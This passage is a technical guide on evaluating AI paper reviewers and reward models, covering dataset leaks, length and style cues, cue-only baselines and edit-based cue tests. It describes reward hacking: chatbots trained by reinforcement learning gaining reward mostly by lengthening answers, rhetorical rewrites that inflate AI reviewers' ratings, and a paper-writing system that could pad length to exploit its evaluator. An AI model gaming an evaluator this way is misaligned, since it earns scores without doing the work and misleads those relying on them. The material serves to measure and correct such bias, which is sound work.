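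DeepReviewer trained on leaky data, but its accuracy suggests that it did not fully exploit the leak. In its ICLR 2024 test set, 43.7% of the papers were accepted. If LaTeX commands were as common there as in the audit, a rule based on them would have been right for about 67% of the papers, compared with DeepReviewer's 64.1%. Its training targets were full reviews, in which the verdict is only a small part. It did about as well on PaperScorer's ICLR test set, which lacks the LaTeX commands. However, some papers in that set may also be in DeepReviewer's training data, which included ICLR 2025 papers.

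In other cases, a model clearly did use a leak. In *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Huang (2018) trained an image classifier to separate good computer-vision papers from bad ones by their appearance. The page headers differed between the two groups, and when Huang left them in, the classifier reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test papers. Without the headers, test accuracy was 92%. Removing a signal and retraining gives stronger evidence than a count, though it takes a second training run.

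### When the reviewed version is missing

Developers can avoid the version problem for some years but not others. According to Konan and colleagues, the initial, rebuttal and camera-ready versions of ICLR papers are all public for 2020 to 2023. *The AI Scientist*, however, states that only camera-ready copies of accepted 2022 papers were available on OpenReview. If Konan and colleagues are right, the name leak in that dataset was avoidable. For ICLR 2024, only the camera-ready version of an accepted paper is public. NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) mostly publish only their accepted papers on OpenReview.

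The simplest remedy is to redact the cues. Alharbi removed author blocks, acknowledgements and reference lists, and cropped out the page headers that named the venue. This removes the obvious signals but leaves the authors' revisions in place.

Redaction can also leave traces in the layout. Konan and colleagues tried to keep the ICLR 2024 papers in their dataset by deleting identifying passages from the text and painting over the same areas in the page images. Painting over an author block leaves a white space of the same height, so everything below it stays where the names had pushed it. In other years, the introduction starts at about the same height on the page in accepted and rejected papers, but in 2024 the positions differed noticeably. The image-reading model remained unusually accurate on the 2024 papers, while the text model was mostly unaffected by what the masking left behind.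 Since both models could read the authors' revisions, the layout is the more likely reason for the image model's accuracy. Konan and colleagues dropped the whole year from training and testing.

Having the LaTeX source makes it possible to avoid such traces. For their arXiv data, they deleted the identifying passages from the source and typeset each paper again in its venue's anonymous review format, so no gap remained. But many of the accepted arXiv papers are versions uploaded after review, and these steps do not undo the authors' revisions. Those revisions may have made accepted papers easier to recognize and helped PaperScorer do better on arXiv than on ICLR.

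Another option is to look for an archived copy of the version that reviewers read. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive and found reviewed versions of only 16 accepted ICLR 2026 papers. Reviewers often quote passages with line numbers, so Alharbi could check these quotations against each copy to confirm that it was the right version. Sundar and colleagues searched arXiv for the last version uploaded before the ICLR 2024 submission deadline, and their final dataset covers 137 papers, all accepted. Both methods favour papers that were online early. Early arXiv copies also often carry author names, so a developer who combined them with anonymous rejected papers would again let author names reveal the verdict.

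It is much easier to download the papers before authors upload their final versions. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, did this for the 50 ICLR 2026 papers they used, after the conference had announced its decisions. Konan and colleagues also downloaded their 2026 papers before the camera-ready stage. Accepted and rejected papers are then the same kind of file, possibly including rebuttal revisions, but it is too late to do this for past years. For those years, only excluding them removes the mismatch completely. This leaves a gap in the training data, which for 2024 meant leaving out a conference with about 7,400 submissions.

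### Rejected papers from another source

Most conferences do not publish the papers they reject, so developers may be tempted to use papers from elsewhere as rejections. For *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Huang collected 5,618 papers from two leading computer-vision conferences as good examples and 1,503 papers from those conferences' workshops as bad ones. Huang acknowledges that some of the workshop papers had also been accepted by a main conference and that others had never been submitted to one. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish conference papers from workshop papers, which is a different task from predicting a committee's decision.

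Some workshops had a limit of six pages, so Huang removed all papers with fewer than seven. But the classifier's input was a grid of eight pages, so a seven-page paper still had a blank page at the end. Heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to a rejection often highlighted incomplete last pages. When Huang ran the classifier on *Deep Paper Gestalt* itself, it gave a 97.4% probability that the paper was bad, which Huang attributed mainly to its incomplete pages.

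The 92% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because calling every paper a conference paper would have scored 80% on the test set of 978 conference papers and 247 workshop papers. Huang estimated that the classifier could screen out half of the papers rejected by the 2018 conference while losing only four of its accepted papers. That estimate assumes that rejected papers look like workshop papers, which Huang could not test with the data.

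*Review Arcade* (2026), a recent dataset, has a milder form of the problem. Its accepted papers come from a 2025 computational-linguistics conference and its rejected papers from an older collection, and the rejected papers are much shorter on average. The paper suggests that short papers are less likely to be accepted and that accepted papers tend to fill the page limit. But because the two groups come from different sources, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to reviewers' decisions and how much to the way the papers were collected. A developer can reduce this risk by taking both groups from the same venue and year, or at least by including equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers from each venue, as Konan and colleagues did for arXiv.

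### Differences between years

Conference rules change, so a paper's format can reveal its year. According to Konan and colleagues, the page limit for ICLR submissions was ten in 2020, eight in 2021, nine from 2022 to 2024, ten in 2025 and nine again in 2026. Revised and camera-ready versions often have a higher limit. In 2022 their limit was ten pages rather than nine, including acknowledgements and some required statements. In a dataset that mixes camera-ready papers with original submissions, a tenth page could therefore reveal that a paper was accepted.

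The year helps to predict the verdict only if the acceptance rate in the dataset varies from year to year. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) reports ICLR acceptance rates ranging from 24.3% in 2023 to 36.0% in 2018. Konan and colleagues removed this cue from their ICLR data by taking equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers from each year.

They could not do the same for arXiv, because accepted papers have a conference year while presumed rejections have only an upload date. In their simple statistical model of countable features, arXiv papers that cite a larger share of work from 2024 or later are more likely to be labelled rejected, whereas ICLR papers that do so are more likely to be accepted. This may be because the presumed rejections on arXiv are more recent on average, although other differences between the two collections could also explain it.

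Ratings are harder to compare across years than decisions are. ICLR used a four-point scale in 2020, a ten-point one in 2021 and a six-point one afterwards. Rejected papers averaged 3.67 in 2020 and 5.03 in 2021, while accepted papers averaged only 5.40 in 2026. An evaluator trained on the raw ratings could reduce its loss by recognizing the year, without judging the paper any better. When Konan and colleagues analyse ratings, they avoid this problem by converting each one to a percentile among papers from the same conference and year.

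### The accept/reject ratio as a cue

Conferences reject most papers, so a model can learn to favour "Reject" before it processes a paper's text. If 30% of the training papers are accepted, the log-odds of acceptance start at ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85. In the earlier worked example, a quality signal that agreed with the decision 70% of the time moved the log-odds by 0.85, so at a 30% acceptance rate a favourable signal only brings a paper to even odds. At 26%, the most accurate rule using this signal rejects every paper, even though the signal is still informative.

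Konan and colleagues measured this effect by training PaperScorer models at the real acceptance rate and testing them on balanced sets. The table gives accept recall minus reject recall in percentage points, so a negative number means the model leans towards rejection.

| Training | ICLR, images | ICLR, text | arXiv, images | arXiv, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real acceptance rate | −9.2 | −34.5 | −43.0 | −49.8 |
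| Real rate, threshold adjusted on validation papers | −6.0 | +27.9 | −10.8 | +8.7 |
| Half accepted, half rejected | +1.8 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −1.6 |

Adjusting the threshold helped in every case, but it made the ICLR text model lean strongly towards acceptance. Balanced training gave the smallest gaps throughout. To balance the ICLR data, Konan and colleagues had to discard rejected papers, which cut the set from about 40,000 to 25,000.

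The ratio should also be reported for each part of a dataset, because it can differ between parts. In the DeepReview data for ICLR 2024, 37.8% of the training papers and 43.7% of the test papers were accepted, while the conference accepted 30.5%.

Raw accuracy shifts with this ratio, but balanced accuracy corrects for it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of the AI Scientist's reviewer on ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024. The reviewer's raw accuracy was 65%, no better than rejecting every paper. Its balanced accuracy was 69%, compared with 50% for rejecting every paper.

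An evaluator trained on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers scores each paper as if half of all papers were accepted. To convert a score into a probability for a conference with acceptance rate π, the developer adds ln(π / (1 − π)) to the score's log-odds. At an acceptance rate of 31%, a score of 0.60 becomes a probability of 0.40.

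## Measuring how much length and style alone predict the verdict

Even after Konan and colleagues cleaned their data, accepted papers had more text, figures and citations than rejected ones. A cue-only baseline, which is a model trained only on such features, measures how well they predict the verdict. Training one takes almost no compute, so a developer can do it before any fine-tuning.

### Building the baseline

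The developer first chooses features that a program can count without judging the research, such as the number of words or the average sentence length. A baseline fitted only on the number of words tests how well length predicts the verdict. Adding topic words or mentions of ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to find out what it contributes) gives the baseline information about the research, so its result no longer reflects length and style alone. Fitting one baseline on length, another on length and style, and a third on all the features helps to separate these contributions.

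The next step is to rescale each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated on the training papers. Logistic regression, the usual classifier for this purpose, then predicts

log-odds of acceptance = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the rescaled features. Fitting chooses b and the weights to minimize −log P(recorded decision), the same loss as for an evaluator with a one-word answer. Each weight is the change in log-odds when its feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

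Finally, the developer scores the baseline and the full evaluator on the same held-out papers. For an evaluator that compares two answers, the simplest baseline always picks the longer one and needs no training.

### PaperScorer's feature regression

Konan and colleagues fitted one regression to their ICLR papers and another to their arXiv papers, using 60 features. The features cover length, references, mathematical notation, topic terms and rhetoric, such as the number of hedging words, but exclude author names, venue labels, ratings and citation counts. The table compares each regression's accuracy with that of PaperScorer models trained on the same source.

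| Predictor | ICLR | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Regression on surface features | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| PaperScorer, text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |

On ICLR, the regression is 11.1 points better than chance and the image model is 18.3 points better. Counting surface features therefore achieves 61% of the image model's improvement over chance. The figure for arXiv is 45%. The regression also scores slightly higher on ICLR than two much larger systems in the same study, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepReviewer (59.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini reading text (60.0%).

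These comparisons are approximate. Konan and colleagues say they fitted the regressions to the full data, but they don't state which papers they used to measure accuracy. They tested the large models only on recent years. With 60 features and about 25,000 ICLR papers, overfitting should add very little to the regression's score, but a different mix of years could affect it more.

Paper length, measured as the logarithm of the word count, has the largest weight on both sources (0.47 on ICLR and 0.48 on arXiv). At a weight of 0.47, one extra standard deviation of length multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.6, raising a 50% chance to about 62%. The next largest weights on ICLR are for the number of sentences in the abstract (+0.23) and a varied vocabulary (+0.21). Long sentences have negative weights on both sources (−0.18 and −0.24).

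### Why the gap does not measure understanding

The 7.2-point gap between the ICLR regression and the image model could overstate or understate how much of the image model's accuracy comes from understanding the research. The image model may also use surface features that are missing from the list, such as the quality of the figures, or combinations of features that a linear model cannot represent, and either would widen the gap without any understanding. Some listed features, such as mentions of ablations, partly reflect the research itself, which makes the gap smaller than it should be.

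The two accuracies also don't show whether the predictors are right about the same papers. Suppose the baseline gets 61 of 100 papers right and the evaluator gets 68. The evaluator could be right about all 61 of those and only 7 of the other 39, which would suggest that it mostly reproduces the baseline's predictions. Or it could be right about all 39 and only 29 of the 61. The developer can tell these cases apart by calculating residual accuracy, the evaluator's accuracy on the papers the baseline gets wrong, which can range from 18% in the first case to 100% in the second.

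Konan and colleagues also added surface statistics, such as page and reference counts, to the text that the models read during training. The text model improved by 0.6 points on 2025 papers and 0.7 on 2026 papers, while the image model got worse by 0.4 and 1.5 points. They suggest that the text model already picks up these features from the paper, which is plausible, but changes this small could also be noise.

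Length cannot explain all of PaperScorer's accuracy. Among the arXiv papers written for AAAI, a general AI conference, accepted and rejected papers are equally long, yet PaperScorer's accuracy is close to 90%. Another cue may explain this result, since the accuracy is well above the 76–80% that noisy NeurIPS decisions would allow, and the prompted models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were close to chance on the same papers. The rejections are inferred, so the two groups may differ in some other way that makes them easy to tell apart.

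### Ten pages in one image

A second experiment reduced the readable text and kept most of the layout. Konan and colleagues shrank the ten pages of each ICLR paper into a single image of 2,380 by 1,512 pixels and trained a model on these images. To estimate how much text was still readable, they had the model transcribe both versions before fine-tuning. It recovered about 80% of the text from separate pages and about 30% from the combined image. Accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%, and AUC from 0.736 to 0.704.

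The combined image did as well as PaperScorer's text model (66.0%), which is given no figures or layout. Konan and colleagues conclude that visual presentation contributes to the prediction, but they cannot separate its effect from that of the text still readable in the image. They conjecture that the image model works through a paper's overall look.

Their caution is justified because the readable 30% may include titles and headings, which are in larger print and convey a lot about a paper. The fine-tuned model may also read small print better or worse than the original model. The combined image still shows how full the pages are, so the experiment cannot separate layout from length. The size of the 2.2-point drop is also uncertain. The image model's 2.3-point lead over the text model on the same test set has a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 4.2 points, and the interval for the drop is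 probably about as wide. Training another model on pages with all the text blurred would show how well a paper's appearance alone predicts the verdict.

### Surface features in earlier review data

Such baselines predate large language models fine-tuned on reviews. In *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) trained simple classifiers on the vocabulary of the abstract and 22 coarse features, such as title length and whether the abstract contains words like "deep" or "neural". Their best classifier reached 65.3% accuracy on ICLR 2017 papers, versus 57.6% for always choosing the more common decision. On three groups of arXiv papers, the improvement was 0.5 to 6.8 points.

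The ICLR result is weak evidence because the test set was small. *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (2021), which reuses the dataset, reports 38 papers in the test set, so an improvement of 7.7 points is about three papers. Detecting an effect of this size requires a test set of many hundreds of papers.

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon et al., 2025) used far more data, 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, and found that the relation between style and acceptance changed over time. The rank correlation between average sentence length and acceptance was +0.046 for 2017–2023 and −0.130 for 2024–2025. Text that scored as easier to read had a slight advantage in the earlier period (+0.020) and a disadvantage in the later one (−0.092). The paper attributes the change to language models raising the general standard of writing. An evaluator trained on the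 earlier submissions could therefore have learned a preference that was wrong for the later ones.

The correlations are small, and the explanation is untested. The change may also come from authors shortening their sentences when they revise, because for ICLR 2024 the analysis probably compares camera-ready versions of accepted papers with the reviewed versions of rejected ones. However, PaperScorer's ICLR regression, which excludes 2024 and draws two-thirds of its papers from 2025 and 2026, also gives long sentences a negative weight.

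A varied vocabulary is associated with rejection in Jung and colleagues' data (−0.061 and −0.023 in the two periods) but with acceptance in PaperScorer's ICLR regression (+0.21). Jung and colleagues measure variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so their measure partly reflects length. PaperScorer uses only the first 5,000 words of each paper and includes length as a separate feature. These differences in method may explain the opposite signs.

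### Length in reward models

Reward models for chatbots provide the most detailed evidence about length. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model's scores rose with length across 4,000 answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones, and that the model then learns this association from their choices.

*A Long Way to Go* measured how strongly reward correlates with answer length on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences. The correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The researchers then used each reward model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, and its rewards rose. To measure how much of the rise came from length, they grouped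 answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bins, so about 98% of the improvement came from writing longer answers. The share was 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the chatbot trained with this formula to the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained with the real reward model. On Stack and RLCD, the formula did one percentage point better than the reward model. The simulated annotators are language models and may favour long answers. But picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained chatbot won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer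 than those from the chatbot trained for length.

Length remains a problem in more recent work. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and reward in a setting where the reward models had been trained to have no length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) showing that length also matters when a checklist replaces learned preferences. Criteria that require something to be present in the answer carried 90.2% of the checklist's weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but length did not help with criteria that require something to be absent. A checklist that gives papers credit for including ablations, limitations and error bars could favour length in the same way.

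### The wording of reviews

Some evaluators learn from the text of reviews, but the tone of that text may be an unreliable guide to the verdict. In *Decoupling Scores and Text*, Wen (2026) found that review text predicted ICLR decisions less accurately than ratings did. Accepting every paper with an average rating above 5.8 was right for 90.65% of the 2025 papers. Classifiers trained on review text scored between 66% and 73%, while always predicting rejection would have scored about 68%. The best prompted model, which read only the sections on weaknesses, reached 81%. The prompted models' scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that Wen tested them on a smaller sample.

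Wen attributes the gap to politeness. Even in reviews of rejected papers, positive words outnumber negative ones, and more than 60% of the comments on nearly every aspect of a paper are positive. But review forms ask for strengths, so even a blunt reviewer would write some positive words about a paper that deserves rejection. Under either explanation, a developer should take the verdict from an evaluator's rating, not from the tone of its review.

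Tone helps predict the decision when ratings are close to the threshold. Among papers with an average rating between 5 and 6, Jung and colleagues found acceptance rates of 35.4% when the reviews were mainly positive, 32.6% when they were neutral and 18.8% when they were negative. An evaluator that reads human reviews to predict the decision could learn this pattern. The pattern doesn't show that harsh wording causes rejections, because reviewers may write more harshly about papers with more serious faults. Within this group, papers rated near 5 may also attract more negative reviews than papers rated near 6.

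### When length is legitimate

Length is probably in part a measure of how much evidence a paper contains. Kang and colleagues correlated the overall recommendations in reviews for a 2017 computational-linguistics conference with the scores for separate aspects of each paper. Substance, which the reviewing instructions define mainly as the amount of work, had the strongest correlation (0.59). The weight on length in PaperScorer's regression may also reflect the amount of work. The regression counts references to figures and tables per page, so if two papers have the same rates, the longer one has more of these references in total.

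Chatbot users also sometimes want long answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias but questions whether the ideal correlation between length and preference is zero, since people often ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues (2025) that tested two ways of reducing the influence of length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

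In the same review data, soundness had a correlation of only 0.01 with the overall recommendation, so an evaluator that copies these reviewers would learn to reward the amount of work and almost ignore whether it is correct. The sample is small, with 275 reviews of papers whose authors had agreed to share them, but it shows that a cue such as length can validly predict reviewers' verdicts and still be a poor guide to quality. Length is also easy to fake by padding.

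Whether an evaluator should use length depends largely on its purpose, as with page layout. A tool that judges whether the evidence supports the claims should respond to the additional experiments in a long paper, but not to the additional words. If it could assess the experiments perfectly, length would add no information. Real evaluators assess them imperfectly, so length remains a useful hint on ordinary papers. Relying on length becomes a weakness if the evaluator supplies the reward for a system that writes papers, because that system controls the length.

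Matching papers on content can show how much of the association between length and acceptance comes from that content. Suppose committees ignore length and accept 60% of papers with many experiments and 30% of papers with few. If 80% of long papers and 20% of short papers have many experiments, committees accept 54% of long papers and 36% of short ones. The 18-point gap disappears when the developer compares only papers with similar numbers of experiments.

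But matching works only if the developer measures the content accurately. Suppose the program that counts experiments puts a fifth of the papers in the wrong group. Of the papers it lists as having many experiments, 94% of the long ones actually have many, but only 50% of the short ones do. The committees accept 58% of these long papers and 45% of the short ones, so a gap of 13 points remains even though length has no effect on their decisions. A developer who found this gap in real data could easily mistake it for a bias towards length.

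Statistical adjustment has the same limitation. *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* looked for words in ICLR 2017 reviews that go with a favourable recommendation, regardless of the paper's subject. The subject was not recorded, so the researchers used the abstract instead. One part of their model predicted the recommendation from the abstract, and a second part learned what the review added to that prediction. Topic words such as "variational" and "generative" then dropped out of the 50 most important words. "Novelty" and "carefully" remained, but so did "adagrad", an optimization method, so the adjustment was incomplete. The paper states that the results can be read causally only if the subject is the sole confounder, meaning the only outside factor that affects both the review's wording and the recommendation. Adjusting for the abstract can also remove too much,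 because a good abstract may reflect good research.

Balancing the training data by length has the same problem. *A Long Way to Go* balanced WebGPT so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. The original model may have relied almost entirely on a spurious cue, or balancing may have removed the examples in which the longer answer won because it was more informative. The accuracy figures fit both explanations. Distinguishing them requires changing the length of an answer without changing its information.

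## Changing the cue while keeping the content

A cue-only baseline shows that a cue predicts the verdict, but it doesn't show that an evaluator uses the cue. A cue intervention tests this by changing the cue while keeping the research the same.

### How to run a cue intervention

The developer picks one cue and an edit that changes only that cue. To change length, the developer might restate sentences already in the paper. To change formatting, they might typeset the same source in another template.

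Each paper also needs a control edit, which changes a similar amount of text but leaves the cue as it was. Some evaluators react to almost any edit, and without a control this looks like a reaction to the cue. If s is the evaluator's score, then

cue effect = mean[s(cue edit) − s(original)] − mean[s(control edit) − s(original)].

If padding raises the average score by 0.05 and the control edit raises it by 0.02, the cue effect is 0.03. Both effects are worth reporting, because a large control effect means the evaluator is unstable.

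The developer should compare verdicts paper by paper. Suppose padding 200 papers turns 14 rejections into acceptances and 4 acceptances into rejections. The acceptance rate rises by only 5 percentage points, but 9% of the verdicts have changed. To get a 95% confidence interval, the developer resamples the papers with replacement thousands of times, recalculates the effect each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each resample has to keep all versions of a paper together, since they are not independent.

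Somebody who doesn't know the scores should then check that the meaning hasn't changed. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) used a language model to generate 28 rewrites of whole papers, and none passed their checks. The rewrites had changed hedges, qualifications about novelty, or whether the authors had completed something or only intended to. When Yang and Wang switched to rewriting single paragraphs, about 70% passed.

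Finally, the test needs an edit that should change the score, such as weakening the main result, because an evaluator whose score stays the same when padding is added may not respond to any other edit either.

### Where an agent's reasoning stops

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can make an evaluator depend on a cue comes from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), which studied evaluators that receive the log of a failed AI agent and name the step that caused the failure. The main test used 311 logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based household game. Each log has 30 steps and one error. In one log, the agent goes to put a book on the sofa before it has found the book. To recognize this as an error, an evaluator should have to compare the step with earlier ones.

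The benchmark's creators planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the agent continue. In ALFAgent, the steps after the error contain no reasoning, so a rule that always picks the last step with any reasoning finds the error in 310 of the 311 logs (99.7%).

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on these labels, with two training runs each. They tested every model on tasks absent from its training data. The fine-tuned evaluators scored 99.7–100%, while GPT-4.1, used as a prompted evaluator, scored 58.8%.

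The next test moved the cue but left the error in place. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another language model, wrote one sentence of task-related reasoning for every empty reasoning field after the error, so the reasoning now ran to step 30. A simpler version put the same generic sentence in each empty field. The table gives the share of logs in which the evaluator named the right step, with both training runs shown for the fine-tuned models.

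| Evaluator | Original log | Generic sentence added | Task reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | 54.7% | 48.2% |
| o3, prompted | 56.3% | 60.8% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 51.4% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0%, 99.7% | 70.4%, 40.5% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

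With the task-related reasoning, the fine-tuned evaluators lost 31 to 99 points and the prompted ones at most 9.

The added text might have misled any evaluator, so two controls measured its effect. Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning. A simple word classifier, which scores each step separately and so cannot detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9.0. The added text alone therefore explains at most about 9 points of the fine-tuned evaluators' losses.

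Xu and Gao ran two further controls on one fine-tuned version of each model. When they added the generic sentence to the steps before the error, which left the stopping point unchanged, neither model lost accuracy. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step made no difference either, so the models did not depend on its exact phrasing. Human reviewers checked 72 of the added passages and found only one minor problem.

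An evaluator may not use a cue even when the cue predicts the right answer. The point where the reasoning stopped identified the error almost perfectly, but the prompted evaluators, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, did not follow it. They gave 361 correct answers on the original logs, and none of these changed to step 30 when the stopping point was moved there.

These results cover one set of logs, one way of planting errors and two small models. The strength of the dependence also varied between training runs. With the generic sentence, one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B lost 13.2 points and the other lost only 1.3.

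### Why the wrong answers do not follow the cue

If an evaluator simply picked the last step with reasoning, its answers should have moved to step 30. Xu and Gao measure this with a follow rate:

follow rate = answers that move to the cue's new position / correct answers that were at its old position.

The follow rate is defined for all answers at the old position, but in these logs that position is almost always the right one. The highest follow rate among the fine-tuned evaluators was 26 of 310, or 8.4%. Their accuracy shows that they use the cue, although the follow rate alone would suggest that they don't.

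Every answer that became wrong was a step after the error, mostly towards the end of the log. In the two runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 216 of 304 and 175 of 309 such answers were step 29, possibly because step 30 was never the correct answer in the training data, since the reasoning always stopped earlier. A model that had learned both patterns would choose a late step but avoid the last one.

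With the generic sentence, by contrast, all the answers that Qwen3-8B lost moved to the step just after the error, the first to contain the added sentence. The model was apparently still relying on where the original reasoning ended, perhaps because a sentence repeated in every later step marks that point almost as clearly as an empty field.

The researchers describe the cue as "the last step with reasoning", but the model may have learned something slightly different. A developer should therefore measure the change in accuracy as well as the follow rate. Similarly, padding papers might not raise the scores given by a paper evaluator that depends on length, but it could still make the evaluator's verdicts less accurate.

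### Residual accuracy

Residual accuracy is the evaluator's accuracy on the cases that a cue-only baseline gets wrong, and a developer can calculate it without making any edits. In the earlier worked example, formatting agreed with the decision 90% of the time and quality agreed 70% of the time. The rule that follows formatting has a residual accuracy of 0%, while an evaluator that used only quality would have 70%.

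Residual accuracy counts only the evaluator's gains, so it should be reported together with its losses. If G is the share of all cases that only the evaluator gets right, and L the share that only the baseline gets right, then

evaluator accuracy − baseline accuracy = G − L.

Xu and Gao applied this to AFTraj, a benchmark with 163 failed agent runs. Their baseline was a word classifier that takes only the current turn of a run as input, so it cannot compare turns. The baseline and GPT-4.1 each found the first faulty turn in 82 runs, but only 36 of these runs were the same. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 runs that the baseline got wrong, a residual accuracy of 56.8% (95% interval 45.8–67.6%), and wrong on 46 runs that the baseline got right.

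GPT-4.1 was therefore not just reproducing the baseline's answers. However, the baseline's mistakes are not a random sample of the benchmark. The baseline found 66% of the errors that researchers had planted but only 20% of those that agents had made on their own. As a result, the agents' own errors account for 44 of the 81 runs it missed, compared with 55 of all 163 runs.

A poor evaluator can also have high residual accuracy. On 168 logs from a video agent, GPT-4.1 was right in 27 of the 45 cases (60%) where guessing the final step failed. But it was wrong in 39 cases where that guess was right, so it was 7.1 points less accurate overall than guessing the final step.

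Residual accuracy is not useful when the cue is nearly perfect. The stopping-point rule misses only one of the 311 ALFAgent logs, so residual accuracy would be calculated from a single case. Of the two methods, only an intervention can separate cue use from judgement in such a dataset.

### Rewriting reviews

Several studies change writing style instead of a single feature. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted evaluators that score the quality of peer reviews. It used 674 human reviews and 4,044 language-model rewrites that kept the judgements and arguments but changed the wording. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and the rewrites on 29 metrics from earlier work, such as depth of analysis and constructiveness. The researchers left out metrics meant to measure style.

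For each metric, they calculated the difference d = score(rewrite) − score(original) and ran two tests. The first checks whether the differences lean in one direction. The second is an equivalence test, which checks whether the average difference is reliably smaller than a margin δ = 0.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences. It is needed because failing to detect a shift is not evidence that there is none. Because they tested 29 metrics, they required a p-value below 0.05/29, or about 0.0017, in both tests.

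The scores shifted significantly on 23 of the 29 metrics, and the other six met the robustness criterion. Those six mostly measure specific content, such as the number of actionable insights or the amount of criticism. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring, 24 metrics kept their classification, but three of the five that changed were among the six robust ones.

The shifts varied widely in size. An overall score on a 100-point scale rose by 5.6 points, or 1.8 standard deviations of the differences. A relevance score on a five-point scale rose by only 0.012, but this shift was still significant in the first test, and the score failed the equivalence test because its margin was also 0.012. The number of insights fell by 0.36 but counted as robust, because that metric was noisy and its margin was 0.9. A margin based on σ thus allows larger shifts in noisier metrics. Developers could instead set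 the margin at the smallest shift that would change a decision.

Three graduate students checked whether the two versions in each of 50 pairs had the same meaning, with two students judging each pair. In 94% of their judgements, both versions gave the author essentially the same feedback. The other 6% cannot explain the largest shifts, because scores in those cases would have to rise by about 93 points out of 100 to produce a 5.6-point average rise.

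Whether scores rose or fell after rewriting depended on the prompt. Most metrics went up, but all five that compare a review with a human-written one went down, including analytical depth, which fell by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

### Rhetoric in papers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrote papers instead of reviews. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 revise 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, changing one aspect of the rhetoric at a time in two opposite directions. For example, one version stated the paper's novelty more assertively and the other more cautiously. Five prompted evaluators then rated every version. The table gives the average change in rating from the original, on a ten-point scale.

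| Aspect | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of language | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Testing rewrites with more signposting and with less helps to separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of rewriting. Rewrites with more signposting were rated 0.19 points higher than the original, but those with less were also rated slightly higher, so part of the gain may come from the rewriting itself.

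The effects are moderate but could change decisions. The share of ratings of 6 or above, which the researchers treat as a weak accept, differed by 13 percentage points between the two evidence versions. Evidence and novelty also affected the soundness and contribution scores more than the presentation score, so the evaluators were not responding only to style.

Stricter instructions did not solve the problem. When the prompt told the evaluators not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, the average rating fell by 1.36 points, but the difference between the two evidence versions was 0.72 points, compared with 0.46 under the standard prompt. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which also uses prompted evaluators to score linguistic rewrites of the same paper, reports that varying the review prompt did not change the direction or significance of any effect.

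Li and colleagues also found that, after rewriting, ratings tended to rise for papers that started low and fall for papers that started high. Noise in the ratings would produce the same pattern, because a paper that gets an unusually low rating by chance will usually get a higher one the next time. Rating the unedited papers twice would show how much of the change is due to noise.

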